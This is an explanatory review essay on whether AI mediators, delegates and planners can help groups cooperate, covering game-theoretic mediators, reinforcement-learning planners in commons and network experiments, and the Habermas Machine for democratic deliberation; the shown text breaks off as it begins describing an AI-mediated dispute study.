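# Whether AI systems can be trusted to support human cooperation at scale, and what trustworthiness would require

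## Cooperation problems, mediators and the meaning of trust

Groups of people often fail to do what would leave every one of them better off. Researchers are increasingly studying whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could help by dividing what a group shares, finding terms opponents can agree on, or acting for individuals when they deal with others. In October 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports such research, cited work on fair division, on learning systems that search for more efficient tax policies, and on language models (the systems behind chatbots) that help people find a consensus. It also warned that biases in a system's training data may influence a group's decision, that malicious people may exploit the system, and that authoritarian governments may gain from it. It recommended starting where the stakes are low and moving to higher stakes only as the tools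 mature and win support.

### The fishery

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not contributing, but everyone is worse off if nobody contributes. When many crews fish the same bay, for example, contributing means leaving fish in the water. A crew that catches an extra tonne keeps all of it, while every crew shares the damage to next year's stock. So each crew gains by taking the extra tonne, whatever the others do. But if they all take it, the stock collapses, and every crew ends up poorer than if all had held back. The same problem arises in a town that needs a flood wall, where contributing means paying a share of the cost.

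The bay is also a commons, or common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to fence off and that one person's use leaves less for others. A lighthouse beam is not a commons, because one ship's use leaves just as much light for the next. A private pond can run out of fish, but it is not a commons either, because its owner can keep people out. Forests, groundwater and irrigation canals are often commons like the bay. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous in a 1968 essay, in which he proposed coercion that the users themselves agree to as the remedy.

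Game theorists reduce the problem to two players and one decision. Suppose that only two crews fish the bay, for a single season, and that each either holds back or overfishes. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A crew therefore earns more by overfishing whether the other holds back (5 instead of 3) or overfishes (1 instead of 0). If both crews follow this reasoning, they earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is called cooperating and overfishing is called defecting.

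### Mediator, delegate, planner

An AI system could enter the bay in three roles, which differ in how much power they carry.

An AI mediator helps people reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. It might collect the crews' views on a closed season, draft a text, and revise it after hearing objections. The crews can ignore the result if they dislike it, but the system still influences its wording and emphasis.

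An AI delegate acts for one person in dealings with others. A skipper might have one bid for fishing quota, or decide each morning how much to catch. The delegate controls only its owner's affairs, and the owner can switch it off, but many delegates together can still produce a result that none of their owners wanted. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes a case in which two parties bargain over a contract through AI agents. Each party chooses between a strong, costly model and a cheap one, and the second party may also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Self-interest leads both to choose the cheap model and the second to add the tool, for a payoff of 3.90 each. If both had paid for the strong model and the second had not added the tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23. Choosing a delegate can therefore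 be a social dilemma even before the delegates interact.

An AI planner allocates resources among the members of a group or recommends who interacts with whom. It holds the most power of the three when its allocations are binding, because it settles everyone's share at once, including those of people who never asked for it. In the contract example, suppose the platform where the agents meet bans the price tool. Both parties still choose the cheap model, and their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, which Madmon and Tennenholtz count as an improvement because they measure welfare by the sum. But the first party's payoff rises from 3.90 to 4.62 while the second's falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so the second party had no reason to agree to the ban. Whoever sets terms for everyone can raise the total at somebody's expense, which is hard for a go-between who needs each side's consent. Madmon and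 Tennenholtz discuss this objection and suggest that designers could require that no one end up worse off.

### How a third party can make cooperation rational

In game theory, a "mediator" has somewhat more power than a go-between who listens and drafts. *Mediators in Position Auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2007) describes it as a reliable entity to which players may give their "right of play". It then moves for them according to a rule fixed beforehand, but it cannot force anyone to use it. Monderer and Tennenholtz had earlier developed the idea for games in which the players know one another's payoffs. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) applies it to the prisoner's dilemma.

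In the bay it works as follows. Each crew now has a third option, which is to delegate its decision for the season. The mediator has announced its rule. If both crews delegate, it holds back for both. If only one delegates, it overfishes on that crew's behalf. A crew's earnings then depend on the two choices in this way:

| A crew's own choice | Other crew holds back | Other crew overfishes | Other crew delegates |
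|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Overfish | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The last column shows that when the other crew delegates, a crew gets 3 by delegating, 1 by overfishing and 0 by holding back. Delegation by both crews is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Each crew gets 3, and nobody has to fine the crews, appeal to their conscience or change what they want.

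The rule works because the mediator overfishes for a crew that delegates alone. If it held back for every crew that delegated, whatever the other crew did, a crew that overfished against a delegator would earn 5 and the delegator would earn nothing, so no sensible crew would delegate. Overfishing instead protects the lone delegator from exploitation and removes the profit in exploiting it. The other two columns of the table confirm that a crew never earns less by delegating than by choosing either alternative.

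It also matters whether a mediator can act or only advise. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a weaker device that only makes recommendations, which works well when people want to coordinate but prefer different arrangements. In their example, two parties must pick a common format for their negotiating agents. One format gives them 5 and 3, the other gives them 3 and 5, and each loses 2 if their choices don't match. They can let a coin toss that both can see decide the format. Each does best to follow it as long as the other does, and over many tosses each averages 4. But no recommendation would get both crews to hold back, because a crew that expects its rival to follow that advice earns 5 by ignoring it. An AI system that only advises can therefore help people settle on one of several stable arrangements, but to secure cooperation in a one-season prisoner's dilemma, a system has to take over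 the decision or change the payoffs.

Ivanov and colleagues report a theorem of Monderer and Tennenholtz for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. In any such game, some mediator can achieve the highest possible total payoff while leaving everyone content to delegate. The theorem establishes that this equilibrium exists, but people may not reach it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that overfishing by both crews also remains an equilibrium. A crew that expects its rival to overfish earns 1 whether it overfishes or delegates, so two suspicious crews can both keep overfishing.

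Cooperation through a mediator gets harder to sustain as the number of players grows. Tewolde and colleagues include a three-player game whose payoffs can be described as contributions to a common fund. Each player holds one unit, and every unit paid in grows by half before the three share the fund equally. If all pay in, each ends with 1.5. If nobody does, each keeps 1. If only one holds out, that player ends with 2 and the two contributors with 1 each. Suppose a mediator plays for all three. If one player withdraws and the mediator keeps contributing for the other two, the one who left earns 2 instead of 1.5, so everybody has a reason to leave. Because the fund pays everyone, the mediator can only remove that incentive by contributing less for the people who stayed. With a thousand players and the same rate of growth, it would have to stop contributing for about two thirds of them as soon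 as one person opted out. Such a severe rule works in theory, but it looks fragile in a real population, where one refusal in a thousand may come from confusion or spite.

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether players would use such a mediator, with language models rather than people as the players. They ran six models released in 2024 and 2025 through four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Without a mediator, all but the oldest model defected almost every time, and the group's average payoff was only 7 per cent of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation. When the models could propose mediators, vote on the proposals and decide whether to delegate to the winner, the figure rose to about 70 per cent. Much of the remaining gap arose because the two weakest models often failed to delegate even when doing so would have earned them more points. Capable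 reasoners with selfish instructions can therefore reach the cooperative equilibrium, but the experiment does not show whether a fishing community would.

### What the mediator game takes for granted

The argument depends on the mediator following its announced rule and on everyone knowing that rule. If either condition fails, the last column of the table no longer describes the crews' situation. A crew that suspects the mediator of favouring its rival, or that does not understand what happens to a lone delegator, has no reason to hand over its decision. A well-intentioned mediator that sometimes errs also changes the calculation. Ashlagi and colleagues include reliability in their definition of a mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues assume that every player knows the mediator's full plan in advance.

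With an AI system, somebody has to establish that both conditions hold. The rule for the two crews fits in two sentences, but in longer and messier games nobody knows the best rule beforehand. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained a mediator by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. The result is a neural network, which has no such short rule that anyone could announce. Their experiments, again with artificial players, also showed that a mediator trained only to maximise total welfare could drive players away, either because its goal differed from theirs or because some players did better by exploiting those who had delegated. The researchers had to add constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each player. They also found that the mediator could raise total welfare further when players committed to it for longer, though this left each player fewer chances to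 leave.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A crew that delegates takes a risk, because the mediator could limit the crew's fishing while the rival empties the bay. Trust means accepting this kind of vulnerability in the expectation that the other party will act as hoped, and therefore checking on it less. The first half of this definition is close to the one Kuipers (2022) adopts from research on organisations in *Trust and Cooperation*. He argues that voluntary cooperation depends on trust because partners may always contribute less than their share or take more than it.

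The second half, about checking, comes from Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. They object that many models equate trust with cooperative behaviour, which makes it impossible to ask whether trust causes cooperation. They instead measure trust by how much monitoring a player gives up. In their mathematical model, a trusting player checks its partner in every round until the partner has built up a good enough record, then checks only occasionally. When checking lowers a player's payoff substantially and the temptation to defect is high, such players sustain more cooperation than players who never stop checking. The model also includes a partner who cooperates until trusted and then defects. If the trusting player checks one round in ten, that partner defects for about ten rounds, on average, before a check exposes it. A community that trusts a machine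 with its fishery likewise saves the labour of checking every allocation but finds out later if something goes wrong.

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make trust warranted. People sometimes trust a fraud who lacks these properties, or ignore a sound forecast that has them. Kuipers cites a well-known account that traces perceived trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. It is easy to ascribe ability to a machine, but harder to ascribe benevolence or integrity. Many philosophers therefore use a separate word, reliance, for acting on a prediction that something will work without ascribing goodwill or responsibility to it, as a climber does with a rope. Whether people can ever trust a machine, rather than only rely on it, is disputed.

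Writers on trustworthy AI usually name three conditions, and the mediator game shows why each matters. Reliability means that the system follows its rule. Transparency lets the people affected know the rule, and Madmon and Tennenholtz expect a mediator that makes its reasons explicit to win more trust and legitimacy. Accountability covers what the game leaves out, cases where the rule was bad or the system broke it. It requires an identifiable person or body that must explain the decision, can be made to change it, and faces consequences if it was wrong.

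### Four positions

People disagree about how much to hand over to AI. Some hold that an AI planner trained on human behavior can sustain a commons that its users would otherwise ruin. Others would let machines draft proposals and search for common ground, but leave every binding decision to people. A third group draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's findings about communities that manage shared resources themselves, and wants the users of a commons to write and enforce its rules, with AI as at most a tool. Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, so any real trust must be placed in the people and institutions that answer for it.

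## The case that an AI planner can keep a commons going

In two experiments, an AI planner kept strangers cooperating where simpler methods failed. The players took part online for real money and were free to act selfishly. In one experiment, the planner divided a shared pool among four players, who had to accept its allocations. In the other, it advised sixteen players on whom to deal with, and they could ignore the advice. Both experiments come from Google DeepMind, and three researchers worked on both, so neither is an independent check on the other.

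### One round of the pool game

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave four players a pool of 200 units, shown on screen as flowers in a field. Each round, a "manager" hands out the flowers, and each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest as earnings. The returned flowers multiply by 1.4 and go back into the field, which can hold no more than 200. If the field empties, it stays empty. A fishery would work this way if an authority set each crew's quota and the crew then chose how much of it to leave in the water.

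Suppose the manager gives each of the four players 50. If each returns 35.7 and keeps 14.3, the field receives 142.8, which grows back to 200 for the next round. Players can therefore safely keep about 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4) of what they are given. If all four do this for 40 rounds, each earns about 571.

Now suppose one player returns nothing. The other three return 107.1 between them, and the field refills only to 150. The defector has earned 50 instead of 14.3, a gain of 35.7. If the manager again divides the field equally, everyone receives 37.5 in the next round, which is 12.5 less than before, so the other three bear most of the loss. But if all four keep everything, the field is empty after one round, and each player has given up 571 to get 50.

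The decline can be fast. An earlier version of *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample screen in which four players receive 50 each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The field falls from 200 to 58.8 in one round.

### Why fixed rules fail

Any manager has to decide how much a player's past conduct should count. The researchers put the choice into a formula with one adjustable weight, *w*:

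allocation = *w* × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − *w*) × pool × (player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

When *w* is 1, everyone gets the same amount whatever they did (the equal rule). When *w* is 0, each player's share of the pool equals their share of the last round's returns (the proportional rule). When *w* is 0.5, half of the pool is divided equally and half proportionally (the mixed rule). After the defection above, with 150 in the pool, the equal rule gives all four players 37.5. The mixed rule gives the defector 18.75 and the others 43.75 each. The proportional rule gives the defector nothing and the others 50 each.

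The equal rule fails because players lose so little by free riding. If one player never returns anything and the other three keep returning 71 per cent, the pool shrinks by a quarter every round. The mixed rule slows the loss to an eighth every round but doesn't stop it, because it still distributes half of the pool regardless of how much each player returns.

The proportional rule keeps the pool steady in the same situation, but it can shut players out permanently. A player who returns nothing even once receives nothing in the next round, and so has nothing to return from then on. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. Smaller differences in what players return have the same effect more slowly. If one player returns 60 per cent of each allocation while the others return 71 per cent, the gap compounds, and after ten rounds the less generous player receives less than a fifth of what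 each of the others does. In a typical game several players drop out early, sometimes leaving only one. That player has every reason to maintain the pool, so it survives, but there is no longer a group to share it.

### Training on simulated players

A better rule would have to respond to the state of the pool and the history of the game, and there are far too many such rules to test on people, so Koster and colleagues first built simulated players. They collected 537 games in which people played under various managers, including a random one and an early prototype of the planner, and trained neural networks to imitate those people. Each network received what a human player would have seen on screen (the allocations, everyone's last returns and the size of the pool) and predicted how much the player would return. The networks had a memory, so a simulated player could respond to events several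 rounds back.

The researchers then had a planner, also a neural network, manage these simulated players repeatedly. Each round, it divided the pool into five parts, one for each of the four players and one to hold back. The researchers rewarded it only for the players' total earnings over the game. Through trial and error, it found a way of allocating the pool that scored well. They then stopped training it and had it manage new groups of real people.

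This method's weak point is its reliance on simulated players that imitate people. During training, the planner may try allocations that no human player ever faced, and the simulated players' responses to those are guesses. If the guesses are wrong, the planner learns to manage the simulated players rather than real people. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, a review from the same research group, accept that results from such simulations are only as valid as the model's fit to real behaviour. In the pool game, the simulated players closely matched later human groups in earnings, inequality and dropout rate, and simulations with them also predicted how people would respond to a new rule that appeared in none of their training games. This is good evidence about the pool game, but its players make only one decision per round, using a slider, and members of a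 fishing community can react in many more ways.

### What happened with real players

In Experiment 1, 640 people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each of the three rules and 40 under the planner. A game could last up to 40 rounds, but the players did not know the number. They earned £0.008 for each point they made up to a randomly chosen round, which gave them little reason to plan to exploit the pool near the end. Even a player who earned the full 571 points would have made less than £5 from them.

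The table measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 0.75 when one player in a group of four earns everything.

| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed rule | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional rule | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
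| AI planner | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

The third column gives two figures for the planner because the paper is ambiguous. Koster and colleagues write that 65 per cent of its games lasted and that 55 per cent "of these" still had all four players, which would be 36 per cent of all games. But the 55 per cent may well refer to all games, because 65 per cent of 40 games is 26, and no whole number of games out of 26 comes to 55 per cent, while 22 out of 40 does. The difference matters because at 36 per cent the planner barely beats the mixed rule at keeping all four players in.

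Total earnings show the planner's advantage over the rules more clearly. Groups under the planner earned about 150 per cent more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the three. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules because most of those groups depleted the pool early and had little left to divide. The proportional rule kept the pool going for about as long as the planner did, but by leaving some players inactive. The mixed rule kept about as many players active in an average round, but the pool ran out sooner.

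Under the proportional rule, the highest-earning groups were the most unequal, but among the planner's games that lasted to the end, they were the most equal. This happened even though the researchers had never rewarded the planner for equality.

### A short exclusion and a way back

The planner did this by sharing the pool fairly evenly when it was nearly full, even with people who had returned little, and favouring those who had returned most when it ran low. To confirm that pool size was driving the change, the researchers gave the planner false readings in games with simulated players. It allocated much as the proportional rule does when the reading was 90 per cent too low, and more equally when the reading was too high.

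The planner also excluded defectors for a short time, typically one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The pause gives the pool time to recover. If the field holds 150 flowers and the three remaining players return 80 per cent of what they get, the pool grows to 168, then 188, then back to 200. The planner can then readmit the fourth player with an allocation large enough to be worth looking after. An offer of two or three flowers from a depleted field would leave that player little to contribute, and Koster and colleagues found in simulation that sharing more equally before the pool had recovered worked badly. Similarly, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who punishes defection but soon forgives it often does well.

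The supplement to the 2024 version shows that the planner sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. A fishing crew that left most of its quota in the water and got no quota the next season would want to know why, and the neural network could not have provided a reason. The researchers later reduced the planner's policy to a simple rule that they could explain to players, and that players preferred to the planner.

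Experiment 4 tested whether people would learn to exploit a forgiving manager with practice. It used 80 new groups, each of which played three games in a row. Half the groups played under a version of the planner retrained on more human data, and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round, so players could not exploit a known last round. The researchers also told the proportional groups that the field would last if everyone kept 29 per cent. The planner's groups earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while those of the proportional groups fell, so experience made the planner work better, at least over three games. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the planner, because the proportional groups did worse despite having both practice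 and good advice.

A simulation with no human players suggests that the trouble with fixed rules extends beyond groups of four. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, linked 50 artificial players in networks where each drew on several overlapping pools. Equal division reduced cooperation to almost nothing. Proportional division kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks where a few players had many connections, a trained planner brought cooperation close to 100 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

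That planner was less robust than it appears from those figures. In longer runs on networks not used in training, its early gains faded in two of the four types of network, and inequality rose. All eight training runs without guidance failed, but seven of eight succeeded when the planner began by imitating hand-written rules, including one modelled on the simple rule from the pool game. The artificial players just copied neighbours who were doing better, so these results don't show how 50 people would behave.

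### Sixteen players in a network

The planner in the pool game controls what everyone gets. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, gave their planner much less power. Sixteen players sit in a network, each linked to some of the others. Every round, each player either cooperates with all of their neighbours or defects on all of them. Cooperating costs 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. A player with five neighbours, all cooperating, earns 0.25 by cooperating and 0.50 by defecting. The planner sees who cooperated and suggests links to make or break, and the players decide whether to accept.

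The researchers again trained the planner in simulation, this time with simpler simulated players. Each player's chance of cooperating came from a formula fitted to human data, based mainly on how many neighbours the player had and how many of them were cooperating. Training lasted up to 50 million rounds, equivalent to more than three million games of the length that people played. Thirty separate training runs produced similar strategies, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The researchers then tested one of the trained planners on 13 groups of people.

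Across all the groups, about 70 per cent of players cooperated in the first round. Where the network never changed, the figure had dropped to 42.8 per cent by the fifteenth and last round. Random suggestions slowed the decline, and cooperation ended at 57.0 per cent. With a hand-written rule that separated defectors from cooperators and linked cooperators to one another, it ended slightly higher, at 61.2 per cent. Under the planner, cooperation rose and finished at 77.7 per cent.

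Earlier researchers favoured the idea behind the hand-written rule, which is that if cooperators cut their links to defectors, defection becomes unprofitable and the cooperators are protected from bad influence. The trained planner instead kept suggesting links between defectors and cooperators, especially at the start. In each of the first four rounds the average defector received 1.4 suggestions to link with a cooperator, compared with 0.9 in each of the last four. The planner also nearly always suggested making links between cooperators and breaking links between defectors, which kept defectors from clustering. Defectors mostly ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. Cooperators made up almost 97 per cent of the well-connected centre.

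McKee and colleagues ran further experiments to test whether this leniency was responsible. They wrote a simple rule that copied the pattern, suggesting that a link between a cooperator and a defector be cut about 5 per cent of the time in the first round and 72 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule worked about as well as the planner. Because the planner also produced networks with unusually many links, they tested two other methods that added links without regard to anyone's conduct, and cooperation fell under both. The treatment of defectors, rather than the number of links, can therefore explain the result.

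### Defectors did at least as well as cooperators

An obvious objection to this planner is that it is unfair, since defectors in its groups never earned less, on average, than cooperators. Moving defectors to the edge of the network hardly penalised them. For example, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 0.30 a round. A cooperator with eight neighbours, seven of whom cooperate, collects 0.70 and pays out 0.40, so also earns 0.30. Under the hand-written rule, by contrast, the advantage of defecting gradually disappeared.

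A defender of the planner can reply that cooperators should compare their earnings with what they would have earned without it. Groups under the planner did well overall and had less inequality than the other groups. A cooperator among people who mostly cooperate may be better off than one in a network where most have stopped cooperating, even if a few free riders earn more. Any player could also refuse a link with a defector.

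That answers the complaint that cooperators lost out, but not the complaint that they deserved to do better than defectors. The people who paid for the group's success did no better than the people who lived off it, partly because of the planner's suggestions. It also doesn't explain why people kept cooperating when defecting paid at least as well. McKee and colleagues concede that short-term self-interest can explain only part of what they saw, and suggest that a preference for fairness and a tendency to conform probably contributed, but they measured neither. A preference for fairness could also turn people against the planner once they notice who is paying for whom. Participants had little time to notice this in sessions that lasted less than half an hour, but residents of a town that ran its flood defences this way would have years.

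This objection applies less to the pool planner, because its defectors at least lose a few rounds of income. Still, both planners avoided permanent exclusion and gave defectors a way back, although nobody programmed them to do so.

### How much the researchers claim

Koster and colleagues drew their players only from the United Kingdom and the United States and collected no demographic data, so they cannot tell whether the planner works better for some groups than for others. They note that their game differs from the usual commons problem, where people help themselves instead of waiting for an allocation. Many fisheries struggle to stop crews from taking more than their quota, and a planner that controls the allocation avoids that part of the problem. The researchers also do not guarantee that the same principles would hold in more complex settings. The players could not talk, vote or punish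 one another, so the experiment does not show how the planner compares with groups that govern themselves.

The planner's advantage also seems to shrink when the resource is under strain, which is when a community is most likely to want help. The evidence here comes only from simulation. The planner had trained on only one pool size and one growth rate, but it still performed well when the researchers made the pool larger or let it grow faster. When they made the pool smaller or slower to recover, every method did worse by about the same amount.

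Somebody also has to decide what goal the planner should pursue. Koster and colleagues rewarded theirs for total earnings, and greater equality came as a by-product. In simulations where they added a reward for equality, earnings fell as equality rose. How much income a community should give up for a more even split is a political question that more training cannot settle.

The researchers who studied networks express the same caution. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that using opaque algorithms to shape human interactions is risky, and cite polarised opinions on social media as an example of an unintended side effect. McKee and colleagues ask who should direct and fund such planners, and insist that communities must remain able to withdraw from, steer or resist them.

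Koster and colleagues think machine learning can help with social and economic problems by "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers". The planner would discover rules, which people could then examine and adopt or reject. This proposal is much more modest than putting a planner in charge of a fishery, and the evidence supports it better, because the simple rules that the researchers distilled from both planners worked about as well as the originals. For the first uses outside the laboratory, they suggest places where it is safe to experiment, such as amusement park queues.

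## The case that machines should propose and people decide

The pool game researchers suggested that their planner propose rules for people to adopt or reject. Some people would apply this division of labour to everything an AI system does for a group.

This arrangement limits the harm a mistake can do, because people lose only an afternoon to a bad proposal, while a crew could lose a season to a bad binding allocation. It also leaves political choices to the people affected. But as in the two-crew fishery, advice alone cannot make cooperation worthwhile. An AI mediator can help the crews write a quota and a schedule of fines, but the crews have to enforce the agreement themselves.

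In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind, a chat assistant that only suggested messages to one participant in a divisive political conversation. That participant could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other participant reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their positions on policy did not change.

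The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, has the more ambitious task of finding a text that people who disagree will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

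### From five opinions to one statement

Five people, who never exchange messages, each spend five minutes writing their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions average 65 words and usually include reasons. One language model uses them to draft 16 candidate statements for the group. A second reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16. The researchers had trained the first model on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the second on the rankings those participants gave.

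The machine now has five predicted ballots, and it picks a winner with a voting rule known as the Schulze method. The choice of rule matters because several of the 16 drafts may be nearly identical. Suppose three members want to lower the age for local elections only, and two want to leave it alone. The machine has drafted three similar statements for the first view and one for the second. If each member simply voted for a favourite, the three could split their votes evenly, and the statement for leaving the age alone would win with two. The Schulze method instead compares statements in pairs. Each of the three similar statements beats the fourth by three votes to two, so one of them wins. (Sometimes majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares the strength of the majorities along each chain.)

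The machine repeats the simulated election to produce several winning statements, which the five people then rate and rank themselves. The same voting rule, applied to their real rankings, selects the group's favourite. Each person writes a private critique of it. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the favourite to draft revised statements, which the group also ranks. Finally, each person chooses between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

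Professional mediators sometimes do something similar, meeting each party alone before making a proposal. Privacy makes it harder for a confident speaker to dominate, and participants do not have to worry about what the others will think of them.

### How the statements fared

The research involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They trained these mediators to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

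The machine's lead over amateurs was modest. The comparison also left out the critiques, so it tested only first drafts, not the full mediation. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements, but they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

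There is good evidence that the critiques improved the text. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into the process by then, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the statements. Participants ranked those statements higher than the others.

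Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The average rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40, so the rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first set. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, where people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation.

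The researchers also found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be working towards a common text, whoever drafts it. This does little to weaken the case for AI mediators, which rests mostly on speed, since the machine produced a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

For a more realistic test, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions in the spring of 2023 and discussed nine questions. Endorsement was about as high as before. On five questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups, though views on Brexit did not change. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39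 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the prison population from 60 to 75 per cent.

Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. If a group's members are misinformed, their statement may be wrong. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, but testing whether a mediator can steer a live group would take separate experiments.

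### What happened to minorities

A system rewarded for endorsement could write what the majority wants to read. To test for this, the researchers used software that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They calculated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group.

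This is probably because the first statement suits the majority, the minority objects, and the revision includes concessions. But the measure is rough, since a person's place on the line accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the positions people reported in the survey.

The participants' own views moved the other way, towards the majority. Among groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Dissenters gained influence over the text but, on balance, lost supporters. This is a problem if people changed their answers to fit in, but not if the others' reasons persuaded them. The researchers checked whether people had drifted towards the majority because they kept reading statements on its side, and found no evidence for this.

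### Fishkin's trilemma

In the early 2000s, Americans began to object to the rule for allocating donor kidneys, partly because it seemed to penalise older people who had stayed healthy. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the alternatives in public consultations and arrived at a new algorithm that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show what public deliberation can achieve and how slow it is.

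The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma. Wide participation, careful deliberation and equality between citizens are all desirable in a democracy, but arrangements that secure two of them tend to sacrifice the third. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but nobody has to think hard about the question. An online forum is open to all and allows discussion, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives a few hundred people equal time to deliberate but leaves everyone else out.

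AI mediation could let more people participate by combining many small discussions. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. None of the 111 mediations would have more than ten contributions to reconcile, and residents could inspect the statements at every stage. Nobody has shown that this works, since the experiments with the Habermas Machine used groups of no more than five. The process could also leave out minority views. A view held by one person at every table would have 100 supporters, but it would never reach the later rounds if the table statements omitted it.

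The alternative is to give the machine all 1,000 opinions at once. Tessler and colleagues warn that this could produce short, bland statements that everyone can endorse because they contain so little. It would also be hard to check whether such statements reflected opinions people had expressed. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention remains the bottleneck however fast the machine works, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. One response is to have AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, but this raises other problems.

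Equality depends partly on the voting rule, which gives every predicted ballot the same weight. A community that wanted stronger protection for minorities could openly change the rule. But counting ballots equally is only fair if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone, and language models may misread people who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. Dishonesty is harder to fix. The system treats what people write as their real views, and participants in the experiments had little reason to misstate theirs. But a skipper with a season's income at stake might exaggerate an objection to move the text towards a bigger quota.

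An AI system could improve deliberation by answering factual questions, as experts do in a citizens' assembly, or by helping people who struggle to put their case into words. The researchers admit that coaching people privately would create opportunities for manipulation. The Habermas Machine neither answers questions nor coaches people, so its results cannot show how well either would work.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

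Political discussion among strangers is calmer than most disputes over a shared resource. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation on people who had been given a reason to be angry. In the scenario, a buyer believes an online seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. People played all 164 sellers. The language model GPT-4o played every buyer and was set up to provoke the kind of conflict that needs mediation. An AI system built on GPT-5 mediated 55 disputes, people recruited online with no professional training mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

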